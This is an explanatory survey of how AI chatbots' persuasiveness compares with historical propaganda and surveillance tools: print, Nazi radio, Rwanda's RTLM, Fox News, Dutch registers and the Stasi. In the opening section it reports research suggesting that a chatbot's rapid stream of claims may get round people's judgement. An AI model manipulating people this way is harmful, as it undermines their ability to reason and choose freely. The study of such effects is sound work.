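# The scale and speed of AI-enabled persuasion, manipulation and coercion compared with earlier tools

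## Persuasion, manipulation and coercion, and how their scale and speed are measured

Persuasion, manipulation and coercion are ways of getting other people to believe or do something. Governments, parties, firms and churches have practised all three using pamphlets, newspapers, radio, police files, advertisements and, more recently, paid commenters who post under false names. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds programs that can write and hold a conversation, and programs that can search recordings and records for particular people. Researchers disagree about whether this changes how many people an organisation can influence, how fast and at what cost. They disagree partly because they measure different things.

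In *Persuasion*, the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) trace the early, pessimistic phase of the debate over the power of mass communication to the growth of mass advertising and the propaganda campaigns of the early twentieth century. The journalist Walter Lippmann wrote in 1922 that citizens were largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders. Edward Bernays, a publicist, defended propaganda in 1928, arguing that even distorted messages often inform people. By 1960, Joseph Klapper had concluded from a review of survey research that mass communication reinforces opinions more often than it changes them, and that view dominated the field for decades. Later field experiments found sizeable effects for some methods and almost none for others.

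The AI side of the comparison is mostly about large language models, which have learned from vast quantities of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write and converse. Companies build chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, on these models. After a model has learned from general text, developers train it further to shape how it behaves, which is called post-training. Anyone using the model can then steer it with a prompt, a written instruction to argue for a certain policy, for example. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 models, in which post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%.

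### An argument, a deception and a threat

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through messages they are free to reject. Suppose a factory owner wants Maria, an employee, to vote against forming a union. He opens the books to her, shows that her pay already matches pay in unionised plants nearby, and points out what the dues would cost. Maria can check the figures and vote as she likes. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) uses a slightly stricter definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, in which the persuader must act intentionally and succeed. DellaVigna and Gentzkow require only a message from someone with a possible interest in changing another person's behaviour. They include messages that convey no information, and exclude payment and coercion.

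If the owner tells Maria that the union dues are twice what they really are, she still votes freely, but on false information. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or getting round their judgement, though philosophers dispute its exact boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main accounts into three. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason, for instance through an influence the target never notices, although guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss and still seem manipulative. The second treats manipulation as trickery that leads the target into a faulty belief, emotion or reason. This fits the false figure for the dues but does not easily explain peer pressure. The third treats it as pressure that stops short of coercion, as when the owner lets Maria see that he would take a vote for the union as a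 personal betrayal. Most who write about such pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation.

The choice between these accounts affects whether a chatbot that makes thirty accurate claims in ten minutes counts as manipulative. The chatbot tricks nobody. But in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that a rapid stream of claims leaves people unable to work out what matters most. Someone who defines manipulation as getting round a person's judgement could call that manipulation even if every claim were true.

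Coercion means getting people to comply by force or by credible threats. In the last version of the case, the owner no longer tries to change Maria's opinion of unions and instead announces that he will dismiss anyone who votes for the union. Kiener's *Coercion* separates physical coercion, such as imprisonment, from volitional coercion, in which the victim still acts but the coercer has arranged matters so that she must comply to avoid harm. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the standard analysis of the volitional kind in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarizes it, the coercer communicates that he will make an option less attractive, the target finds this credible, and she gives up the option at least partly for that reason.

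Whether the owner can coerce Maria depends on whether his threat is credible. If the ballot is secret, he cannot find out how she voted, and the threat is empty. If he has informers in the canteen, the same threat may be enough. Persuading people requires their attention and some degree of belief, whereas coercing them requires knowing what they do and being able to hurt them for it. A machine that writes better messages therefore helps a persuader directly, but helps a coercer only if he already has that knowledge and power. Persistent surveillance, threats and punishment, whether by a state or a violent partner, amount to coercive control.

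The boundary of coercion is also unclear. A bonus for voting against the union would be an offer, and many theorists hold that offers do not coerce. But whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what it is compared with. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises not to if the slave does as he asks. This is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick judged it a threat because the slave himself would prefer the morally required course of events to the usual one.

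### Receiving and accepting

Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, treated opinion change as a two-step process in which people receive a political message and then accept or reject it. His 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, added that people answer survey questions by sampling whatever considerations come readily to mind. The combined account became known as the Receive-Accept-Sample model. According to a teaching summary, *John Zaller's RAS Model*, people who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to encounter and understand messages about it, and people resist arguments that clash with their predispositions only if they know enough to notice the clash.

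These rules have opposing effects, so a message can change the views of moderately attentive people most. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 90% of highly attentive people receive a message and 5% of those accept it. The message then changes the views of 4.5% of the group. If 50% of moderately attentive people receive it and 20% of those accept it, it changes the views of 10%. If 10% of inattentive people receive it and 40% of those accept it, it changes the views of 4%. Zaller found a pattern of this kind in American opinion on the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more favourable to the war, in line with the more prominent message of the time, while highly informed liberals encountered an emerging case against the war and became less favourable to it.

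Two decades later, Zaller (2012) still defended the core of the model in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, but conceded that he had overstated the importance of the opinions it explains. Voters often repeat their party's line to an interviewer but give it little weight when they vote. This matters for any study, including studies of AI, that measures success by survey answers.

### Scale and speed

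Four quantities determine how much a persuader achieves for the resources used. Exposure is the number or share of people who receive a message, which may be far below the number it was sent to. The persuasive effect is the difference in attitude or behaviour between people who received the message and a comparison group. Persistence is how much of that difference remains after a given time, such as a week or a year. Resources are the money and labour used.

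An advertisement might reach 5 million people and change the vote of two in every thousand, while a chatbot conversation might change one vote in ten but reach only 20,000 people. The conversation is fifty times as persuasive, but the advertisement changes 10,000 votes and the conversation 2,000. If each showing of the advertisement costs 10 pence and each conversation £1, a changed vote costs the advertiser £50 and the chatbot's owner £10. If a tenth of the people persuaded by the advertisement and half of those persuaded by the conversation still hold their new view on polling day, each campaign changes 1,000 votes. A claim that one tool is "more powerful" than another therefore means little unless the measure is specified. The dispute over AI is largely about exposure, which in practice varies far more than persuasiveness, according to the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters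 More Than Persuasiveness*.

Researchers measure persistence least often, because it requires finding the same people again. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion* that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months after a single conversation with an AI system and found that an initial shift of 12.9 points on a 100-point scale had shrunk to 1.9.

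The speed of persuasion can mean the time it takes to produce a message, to deliver it or to adapt it to the listener. Machines have changed production time most visibly. In the experiments of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, champion debaters needed about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words with a delay of less than a second. Delivery time depends on the medium. A radio talk reaches all its listeners at the same moment, however long the script took to write, whereas a pamphlet travels no faster than the person carrying it. Adaptation time also varies. A newspaper editor answers objections in the next edition, if at all, and a canvasser answers them at once, but for one household at a time. A chatbot can answer them at once in a great many conversations simultaneously.

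The slowest part is often getting access to a channel where people already look or listen. Soldiers can seize a radio station overnight and reach its existing listeners. Getting access without force takes longer. Cable companies in the United States, for example, added Fox News town by town between 1996 and 2000. Someone who can generate a million letters in an hour still has to get people to open them.

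### The persuasion rate

To compare a leaflet with a television channel, one needs a measure that allows for differences in exposure. The usual one is the persuasion rate, which Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced in 2007 in a study of Fox News. It is the share of people who changed their behaviour among those who received a message and did not already agree with it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

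f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here f is the persuasion rate in per cent, T is the treatment group, which the persuader targets with the message, and C is the control group, which is not targeted. The shares of each group that do what the persuader wants are yT and yC, and the shares that receive the message are eT and eC. The share that would have done what the persuader wants without any message is y0. Researchers can seldom observe y0, so they usually use yC instead, which is safe if few people in the control group received the message or if its effect was small.

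In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, a campaign mails reminders to vote, and turnout is 1 percentage point higher in the treatment group than in the control group. Only 10% of the treatment group received the reminder, and 80% of people would have voted anyway, so this small difference corresponds to a persuasion rate of 100 × 0.01/0.1 × 1/0.2, or 50%. Of every 1,000 people in the treatment group, 100 got the reminder, and 80 of those would have voted without it. The extra percentage point is 10 people, which is half of the 20 who were left to persuade.

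Real rates are mostly lower. In the 1920s the political scientist Harold Gosnell sent 3,000 people a card about the need to register as voters, and sent nothing to 2,700 others. Registration was 42% in the first group and 33% in the second, which gives a persuasion rate of 13.4% if everybody read the card. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, the rate was 15.6% for canvassers who visited in person and 1.0% for cards with the same content sent by post.

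The formula gives an accurate rate only if the figure for exposure is accurate. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of how politicians' rhetoric of blame affects donations, estimates a rate of 0.94%, assuming that the rhetoric could have reached everyone in the average county. If it could have reached only a tenth of them, the same data would give a rate of about 9.45%.

Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, object more basically that the formula does not, in general, give the persuasion rate of any actual population. It divides the effect on the people the message reached by 1 − y0, which is an average for everybody. Suppose the 100 people who got the reminder were all habitual non-voters and 50 of them voted. Turnout rises by 5 points, and the formula returns 250%, which is impossible for a share. Jun and Lee instead offer bounds on the rate for the whole population,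 which is at least (yT − yC)/(1 − yC) if the message puts nobody off. For the original reminder this minimum is 5%, and with so few people exposed the data cannot rule out any higher figure, up to 100%. The formula's figure of 50% holds only if the people who got the reminder were like everyone else.

### Reading the experiments

Most results on AI persuasion are given in percentage points, which readers easily confuse with per cent. If turnout goes from 40% to 42%, it rises by 2 percentage points, or 5 per cent. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by 2.94 points more than a fixed message from the same model, which made the conversation 41% more persuasive. Their figure of 51% for post-training is also relative, so it would add about 4 points to an effect of 8 points.

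A point can also mean either one person in a hundred who signs, votes or gives, or one step on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100. An average shift of 10 steps on that scale might mean that everyone shifted their views slightly or that a few people changed sides.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert shifts in attitude into standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation on a 100-step scale is 20, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations is 3 steps. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report that conversation with a chatbot raised support for a petition by 0.15 standard deviations and the share of people who signed it by 19.7 percentage points. One cannot infer the second figure from the first, because the effects on support and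 on signing were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.05) across 15 combinations of model and conversation type.

Every such figure is a difference from a control group. Researchers assign people to groups at random, so that on average the groups differ only in the message. The control group may get nothing, or may chat with an AI system about a neutral topic. The neutral chat cancels out any effect of chatting itself.

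How participants encounter the message matters more than the choice of unit. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people, usually for pay, assign them to see a message or hold a conversation, and then question them. Nearly everyone receives the message, so the study measures acceptance but provides little evidence about reception. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues caution that this captive attention may be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. A field experiment takes place in people's ordinary lives, where they may never encounter the message or may ignore it. When Randall Lewis and David Reiley tested a retailer's advertisements on more than a million and a half Yahoo users, only 64% of the treatment group ever had one appear on their screens. The treatment group bought 3% more than the control group, but even with so many people, that difference could be due to chance. Repeated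 exposure is even harder to study. Baum and colleagues think an experiment would need an unrealistic number of respondents to detect the cumulative effect of repeated exposure to partisan media.

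## Print, radio and television as tools of mass propaganda

Newspapers, radio stations and television channels reach the same people day after day, which is hard to reproduce in an experiment. To measure the effects, economists look for natural experiments, in which an accident, such as a hill blocking a signal or a cable company's rollout schedule, gave one town a medium that a similar town lacked. These studies cover periods as far back as the first decades of printing.

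### Print

Before Johannes Gutenberg began printing in Mainz around 1450, a scribe needed days or weeks to copy a text. By 1500 the price of a book had fallen by about two-thirds. Pamphlets of a few pages were even cheaper, and a printer could set and sell one within days. Printers in other towns copied whatever sold. Martin Luther's theses against the sale of indulgences circulated across Germany within weeks in 1517, and the first 4,000 copies of his address to the German nobility sold out almost as fast in 1520. Historians estimate that German presses produced six or seven million pamphlets in the first decade of the Reformation, more than a quarter of them Luther's. Most Germans could not read, so a pamphlet's reach depended on preachers and people who read aloud.

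*Printing and Protestants* (2014), by the economist Jared Rubin, estimates that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. Printers settled in rich and literate cities that might have turned Protestant anyway, so Rubin used closeness to Mainz to predict which cities had an early press. The first printers learned their trade in Mainz and tended to set up nearby. The estimated effect is large, but it covers a century, and it is reliable only if closeness to Mainz affected religion through printing alone. It also includes everything else a press did for a city, such as spreading schoolbooks, so it does not measure how persuasive Reformation pamphlets were.

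DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that between 1868 and 1940 the arrival of another newspaper in an American county raised turnout, with a persuasion rate of 5.1%, but that partisan papers had no significant effect on the Republican share of the vote. In a 2005 experiment in Virginia, researchers gave people free subscriptions to either the left-leaning *Washington Post* or the right-leaning *Washington Times* a month before an election. The *Post* raised the share who said they had voted Democratic by 11.2 points, a persuasion rate of 20%. *Times* subscribers also moved slightly towards the Democrats, though that shift could be due to chance. One explanation is that both papers carried news that favoured the Democratic candidate.

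### The Four Minute Men

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, it had no medium that could reach the whole country at once. The government's new propaganda agency, the Committee on Public Information, therefore relied on volunteers who spoke in cinemas during the four minutes or so it took the projectionist to change reels. The committee chose the topics, such as conscription, war bonds or saving food, and mailed the speakers bulletins with arguments and sample speeches. It could change the topic nationwide in a week or two. The speakers were mostly local men whom the audience already knew.

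By the end of the war the committee counted about 75,000 volunteers, 755,190 speeches and a total audience of 314 million. Some later accounts give 7.5 million speeches, but the lower number is more plausible, since it implies about 416 listeners per speech instead of about 40. With a population of roughly 103 million, the average American would have heard three speeches. The committee had an incentive to count generously, but its figures still give a rough idea of the labour involved. The speeches add up to about 50,000 hours of talking, excluding preparation and travel, so each hour of speaking reached about 6,000 listeners.

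Nobody measured what the speeches achieved. People bought war bonds in huge quantities, but the government was also using posters, newspapers, censorship and prosecutions, and there was no comparable set of towns without speakers. Listeners faced social pressure as well as argument, since a man who declined to buy a bond after a neighbour's appeal did so in front of his other neighbours.

### From Lippmann to "minimal effects"

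Wartime campaigns like these led to Lippmann's pessimism about democracy in 1922. As DellaVigna and Gentzkow summarize his argument, citizens in a democracy must form opinions on matters they cannot observe for themselves, so those in power can shape the opinions that are supposed to control them.

The first careful studies of voters found little sign that mass media changed how people voted. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet repeatedly interviewed a panel of about 600 residents of Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign, and published the results in 1944 as *The People's Choice*. After months of speeches, newspapers and broadcasts, most of the panel were more convinced of the views they had started with. Very few changed parties, and those who followed the campaign most closely were, if anything, the least likely to switch. A second study, of the 1948 election,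 found much the same. Klapper based his 1960 conclusion that mass communication mainly reinforces existing opinions on research of this type, and the view became known as "minimal effects".

These studies could do little to correct for the fact that people choose what they read and hear. Committed partisans choose the most politics, so heavy exposure goes together with firm opinions even if the messages are persuasive. The researchers also had no group of voters whom the campaign had missed, so a panel study would record no change if the two parties' messages cancelled each other out, or if a message kept a wavering supporter from leaving. Detecting such effects requires a place that a one-sided message did not reach, for reasons unrelated to local politics.

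### German radio before and after Hitler's appointment

German radio began in 1923 and had nearly 5 million subscribers by the end of 1933, in a country of 65 million people. Subscribers paid 2 marks a month, about two hours' pay for a skilled worker and four for an unskilled one. The stations mostly avoided politics until 1929, when the Nazis and other right-wing parties organized a referendum against war reparations. The government responded by broadcasting its own political news and speeches, while keeping the Nazis off the air almost entirely. After President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, the broadcasts favored the Nazis instead. Hitler, who had never spoken on the radio before, did so 16 times in the five weeks before the election of 5 March.

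Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these two changes in content to estimate radio's effect on the Nazi vote. They had no direct record of who listened, so they calculated signal strength in more than 900 districts from each transmitter's position and power and the surrounding terrain. A stronger signal went with more subscribers only between two thresholds. Below the lower one, reception was too poor to be worth paying for, and above the upper one it was already good. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed from one election to the next in districts with stronger and weaker signals.

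Broadcasters put transmitters near big cities, where people voted differently for other reasons, and much of Germany is too flat for hills to make reception vary at random. Adena and colleagues therefore compared districts within the same region and adjusted for population, distance to the nearest large city, religion, occupation, unemployment and votes cast in 1924. Signal strength had no significant relation to the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. Stronger evidence is that the effect changed sign between 1930 and 1933 even when the researchers held the signal at its 1928 level. A hidden feature of districts with good reception could explain this only if its influence on voters reversed at the same time as the programmes changed.

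In September 1930, when radio carried pro-government news, the Nazis won 18.2% of the vote. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the party would have won 22.3%, close to the Social Democrats' 24.5%. In March 1933 the Nazis won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio. The 2.9-point difference amounts to more than a million votes and about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932. The estimated effects were about 60% larger for 1930 and twice as large for 1933 when the researchers used actual radio subscriptions, with signal strength only as a predictor of them.

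Assuming four voters listened to each subscribed set, the persuasion rate was 36.8% for the government's message in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazis' in 1933. The Nazis' lower rate is surprising given the reputation of their propaganda. Adena and colleagues point out that the 1933 campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a set. It is also easier to put people off a party than to win their votes for it. The 2.9 points reflect the silencing of the Nazis' opponents as well as Hitler's speeches, because the comparison runs from November 1932, when radio was hostile to the Nazis, to March 1933, when it was friendly.

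That election also involved coercion. The new government had suspended civil liberties and arrested Communist leaders, and Nazis were attacking Social Democratic meetings. This happened in districts with and without good radio reception, so comparing them should remove most of its effect. But the comparison cannot measure how well the broadcasts would have worked in a free campaign.

Once the dictatorship was established, votes no longer measured opinion, so Adena and colleagues looked at anti-Semitic acts by ordinary Germans. Their first measure was the number of Jews deported from each city before the mass deportations began in 1942. Most secret police cases against Jews started with a denunciation by local people, so these early deportations partly reflect how willing residents were to inform. The second measure was the number of readers' letters to *Der Stürmer*, a violently anti-Semitic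 newspaper. A radio signal one standard deviation stronger, a typical difference between cities, was associated with 21% more deportations and 22% more letters.

These averages conceal opposite effects in different cities. The researchers divided cities with medieval Jewish communities according to whether residents had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350, which they used as a measure of local opinion. Where there had been pogroms, radio had roughly three times its average effect. Where there had been none, the same difference in signal strength was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. The far-right vote in 1924, a more recent measure of opinion, gave a similar pattern, except that radio's effect did not reverse.

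Adena and colleagues infer from the reversal that at least part of the broadcasts' effect was persuasion, and that listeners who recognized the propaganda as false thought worse of the regime for it. Radio could have increased denunciations by informing people who already hated Jews that the state would not punish them, but that would not explain a decrease.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

Hutu extremists with close ties to the government founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which began broadcasting in Rwanda in July 1993. They designed it to entertain, with popular music, phone-in shows and gossip, and it quickly became the country's most popular station. After President Juvénal Habyarimana's assassination on 6 April 1994, extremists took over the government, and soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority in about a hundred days.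 Throughout the killings, RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi. Its two transmitters had a combined output smaller than the power of an electric kettle.

Rwanda's terrain, unlike Germany's, was ideal for a natural experiment. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) calculated which parts of 1,065 villages could receive the station and compared villages within the same commune, a local administrative area. He adjusted for altitude and distance from the transmitters, so the remaining differences in reception depended mainly on whether a hill happened to block the signal. He measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organized violence, mostly in militias, and 432,000 for individual violence.

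An increase in coverage of one standard deviation was associated with 12–13% more participants. Nationwide, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to the station. He attributes about 6,000 extra militia participants to reception in their own villages and another 16,000 to reception in neighbouring villages. He found no such spillover for individual violence. This fits perpetrators' accounts that the broadcasts influenced a small number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

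The station also used incentives and threats. Its broadcasts told Hutus that the authorities would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that anyone who refused to take part was an accomplice of the enemy. The threat was credible because militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A listener who joined in might have come to hate his neighbours, wanted their cattle or feared for his life, and the prosecution records do not show which motive he had.

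Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argues that radio reception is a poor measure of who listened. According to Yanagizawa-Drott's data, only about a fifth of Rwandans lived within range of RTLM, yet a third of households owned a radio. In Zambia and Kenya, people carried radios to their fields, and in Rwanda most fields are on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then came down and told people what he heard.

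Danning also tested whether a village's radio reception helps predict its number of perpetrators. Given two villages, Yanagizawa-Drott's model picked the one with more perpetrators 64.4% of the time with the radio data and 64.5% of the time without it. Danning cites an analysis by the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm that found no significant link between radio coverage and killing at the level of communes.

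These objections are not equally strong. If people in villages with poor reception heard the station elsewhere, the villages would differ less in listening than in reception, which would usually make the estimated effect too small. It would be too large only if the errors were systematically related to violence. Danning thinks this is possible because a resettlement programme had moved many families to hillsides or valley floors. A factor that caused a tenth of the violence could also add little to a prediction that depends mostly on other factors. Yanagizawa-Drott's method depends on comparing villages within communes, and an analysis of whole communes discards those comparisons. Danning, who did the research as an employee of an American free-speech organization, accepts that the broadcasts probably had some effect.

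In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus reasons that if RTLM had set off the genocide, the killing should have begun first where people could hear the station. He compared four possible maps of its range with the dates on which violence began, and none clearly fitted. The judgment against the station's founders lists only about ten cases in which an attack followed a broadcast naming a person or place. However, Straus's maps are rough, and even the strength of the transmitters is uncertain. A technician testified that the one on Mount Muhe was weaker than the one in the capital, whereas the government data that Yanagizawa-Drott used list it as ten times as powerful. Straus concludes that the radio had a "marginal but real impact". This is far less than the popular image of a station that drove a nation to murder, but it is compatible with an estimate of 10%.

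### Fox News

Rupert Murdoch launched the Fox News Channel in October 1996. He needed cable companies to carry it, but they had limited room and often had to drop one channel to add another. He reportedly paid them $10 or more per subscriber. Companies signed at different times, so neighbouring towns got the channel in different years. By November 2000 it was available in 20% of towns with cable, which held about 34% of the population of the states studied.

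DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, compared voting in 9,256 towns. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had received Fox News than in towns that had not. Before the channel existed, the same towns had not been moving towards the Republicans any faster than others. Nationwide, the effect comes to about 200,000 votes, which is tiny but was probably enough to decide the 2000 election. The Republican share also rose in Senate races, most of which the channel hardly covered, so viewers seem to have changed their general outlook, not just their opinion of George W. Bush.

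The channel's estimated persuasiveness depends on who counts as a viewer. About 17% of people said they had watched it in the past week, but only 3.5% recorded half an hour or more in a viewing diary. The estimated persuasion rate is 3–8% using the first measure and 11–28% using the second. The result was also sensitive to the analysis, since an earlier draft of the paper had found no effect.

Later research has mostly confirmed that Fox News affected voting. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, relied on the fact that people watch a channel more if it has a favourable position in the cable line-up, which has little to do with local politics. They estimated that watching Fox News for an extra two and a half minutes a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among the viewers affected. Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024), in *From viewers to voters*,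 found that between 2000 and 2020 the channel moved Americans' ideology and party loyalty to the right, helping Republican candidates at several levels of government. This is some of the best available evidence on sustained exposure, and the influence did not wear off as viewers got used to the channel's slant.

Another account holds that the main effect is on politicians. Arceneaux, Dunaway and colleagues studied how the spread of Fox News affected candidates for the House of Representatives. The political scientist Markus Prior takes their work to suggest, ironically, that the channel may sometimes matter because lawmakers believe it does. If so, a medium can change policy without persuading many voters, and a persuasion rate won't measure that effect.

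### Why both older views needed revising

In their survey of partisan news, DellaVigna and Gentzkow find fairly consistent persuasion rates of 10–20%, although the raw effects range from about half a point for Fox News to 2.2 points for an independent Russian television channel in 1999 and 11.2 points for the *Washington Post*. Most of the gap disappears after adjusting for exposure. If a medium persuades one in ten of its unconvinced viewers but few people watch it, a study of the whole electorate can easily miss the effect. This is one reason the minimal-effects researchers found so little. They also had no unexposed group for comparison, which would have let them count the supporters a message retained as well as those it won.

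The same numbers fit poorly with Lippmann's view. Even at a persuasion rate of 20%, four out of five people who could have been persuaded were not, and Nazi radio had the opposite effect on some of its listeners. Competition also weakens a one-sided message. Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, whereas Germans who disliked the government's news in 1930 had no Nazi station to turn to.

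Part of the older research has held up well. In 1955 Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz argued that mass media influence most people indirectly, through acquaintances who follow the news and pass it on. The spread of militia violence between Rwandan villages fits that pattern, and the Four Minute Men program was designed to work the same way.

A persuasion rate also depends on what the persuader wants people to do. For the Russian channel, DellaVigna and Gentzkow give a rate of 10.2% for getting people to vote for an opposition party, while Adena and colleagues cite 65% for getting them not to vote for the government's party. The 10–20% range is therefore not a constant. Natural experiments also tend to come from unusual moments, when one side gained or lost a whole channel. In an ordinary campaign both sides are on the air, and much of each side's effect may only offset the other's.

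### How fast control changed hands

Building an audience usually took years. German radio needed a decade to reach a third of households, and Fox News needed four years to become available to about the same share of Americans. RTLM became popular within months, but about a third of Rwandan households already owned a radio when it began broadcasting. Taking over an existing audience was quicker. The Nazis began daily campaign broadcasts on 1 February 1933, two days after Hitler's appointment, and by 5 March they had undone the electoral effect of nearly four years of earlier pro-government radio. In Rwanda, allies of the extremists who seized power in April 1994 already ran RTLM, and it became the voice of the new government within days.

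Franz von Papen's conservative government made the Nazi takeover of radio easier in the second half of 1932, when it centralized control of Germany's regional broadcasters under the Ministry of the Interior and required every station to carry a daily government hour. Hitler's ministers inherited this system a few months later. They took until the autumn of 1933 to replace staff they considered unreliable and gain complete control, but they had needed only a small part of that control to win votes in March.

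## Files, informers and secret police

A radio talk takes the same effort to write whether a thousand people listen or ten million, but coercion is harder to extend to more people. To keep its threats credible to millions of people for years, a state has to watch them, record what they do, find the relevant records when they are needed, judge what they mean and carry out punishments. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work by hand, so a government's power to coerce depended on how many people it could pay and trust.

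### Registers and punched cards

Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept a population register that made it much easier to find people. Unlike a census, it continuously recorded where each person lived, whom they married and when they moved. Young's *Administration II* quotes a 1936 remark by H. W. Methorst and J. L. Lentz, the officials in charge, that the data could in theory become complete enough to form "a paper human who represents the natural human". They hoped the register would simplify local administration and help social research.

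Germany occupied the country in 1940, and by early 1941 Lentz had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Roma. These registers and the accompanying identity cards helped the authorities seize people for deportation to the death camps (Seltzer and Anderson, *The Dark Side of Numbers*, 2001).

Most of the gain in speed came from sorting. The Netherlands had almost 9 million inhabitants, about 140,000 of them Jewish. A clerk picking out the Jewish residents' cards from an unsorted file of the whole population, at five seconds a card, would need 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Once someone has filed those cards separately by address, finding the Jewish residents of a street takes minutes. The occupiers avoided the initial search by ordering Jews to register themselves, and nearly all did.

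Punched cards made sorting faster still. The holes in each card stood for a person's sex, age, religion or occupation, and a machine read them and dropped the cards into separate trays. Sorting machines in the 1930s handled about 400 cards a minute, more than thirty times as many as the imaginary clerk. IBM's German subsidiary, Dehomag, won a huge contract for the German census within months of Hitler's coming to power in 1933, according to the magazine Significance.

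Historians dispute how much punch-card machines contributed to the Holocaust. Edwin Black argued in *IBM and the Holocaust* that they were central to it. Sceptics reply that census cards normally held coded characteristics and no names, so officials could use them to count the Jews in a district but not to find where they lived. Seltzer and Anderson point out, however, that counts for a small village or a city block can be enough to plan a raid. The killers often needed much less data than that. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims*, they used local knowledge as well as paper records, and in the occupied Soviet Union they shot well over a million Jews with little help from registers or machines.

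The importance of the Dutch register is also uncertain. About 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of the Jews in Belgium and 25% in France. Yet Belgium had kept a population register since 1847, according to the educational site Lernen aus der Geschichte, so having a register cannot explain the whole gap. Historians also point to the cooperation of Dutch officials and police, the strong position of the SS in the occupation government, and the lack of forests or mountains to hide in.

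A comparison within the Netherlands avoids most of these problems. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, although both groups lived under the same occupation. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many refugees had avoided registration. But the refugees had also seen the Nazis in power before and may have gone into hiding sooner, so registration may not explain all of the difference.

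### One officer for every 1,200 people

East Germany, the Communist state of 1949 to 1990, built a far larger apparatus for watching its citizens. Its Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was a secret police, an intelligence service and a criminal investigation agency in one. Gieseke's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit* puts its full-time staff at 91,015 on 31 October 1989, nine days before the Berlin Wall opened. Jedlitschka's *The Lives of Others* (2012) gives a figure of 189,000 unofficial informers, in a population of 16.4 million. The Stasi therefore had one employee for every 180 people, while the Soviet KGB had one for every 595. Counting informers as well as employees, the Stasi had one for every 59 people.

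The number of informers is less certain than the number of staff. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that the figure of 189,000 replaced an earlier estimate of 174,000. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) gives about 142,000 for the 1980s, which would mean about one staff member or informer for every 70 people.

Only about half of the full-time staff did secret-police or intelligence work, even in a broad sense. In Gieseke's breakdown for the 1980s, 22% were guards, 6.7% did typing, and 15% were "political-operative" officers, who did core work such as running informers and investigating suspects. There were about 13,700 of these officers, or one for every 1,200 East Germans.

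The Stasi could not have followed many people day and night. Keeping two watchers on one person at all times takes 336 hours of work a week, or eight people working 42 hours each. If all 91,015 employees, including cooks and typists, had done nothing else, they could have followed about 11,400 people, or 0.07% of East Germany's population.

Informers were much cheaper. They kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours they would have met anyway, so the main expense was probably the time an officer spent meeting them and writing up what they said. Unlike the Nazi secret police, which relied on denunciations, the Stasi generally turned volunteers away and chose its own recruits. Some agreed out of conviction and others for personal benefits, such as help at work. Lichter and colleagues note that officers very rarely forced anyone to inform.

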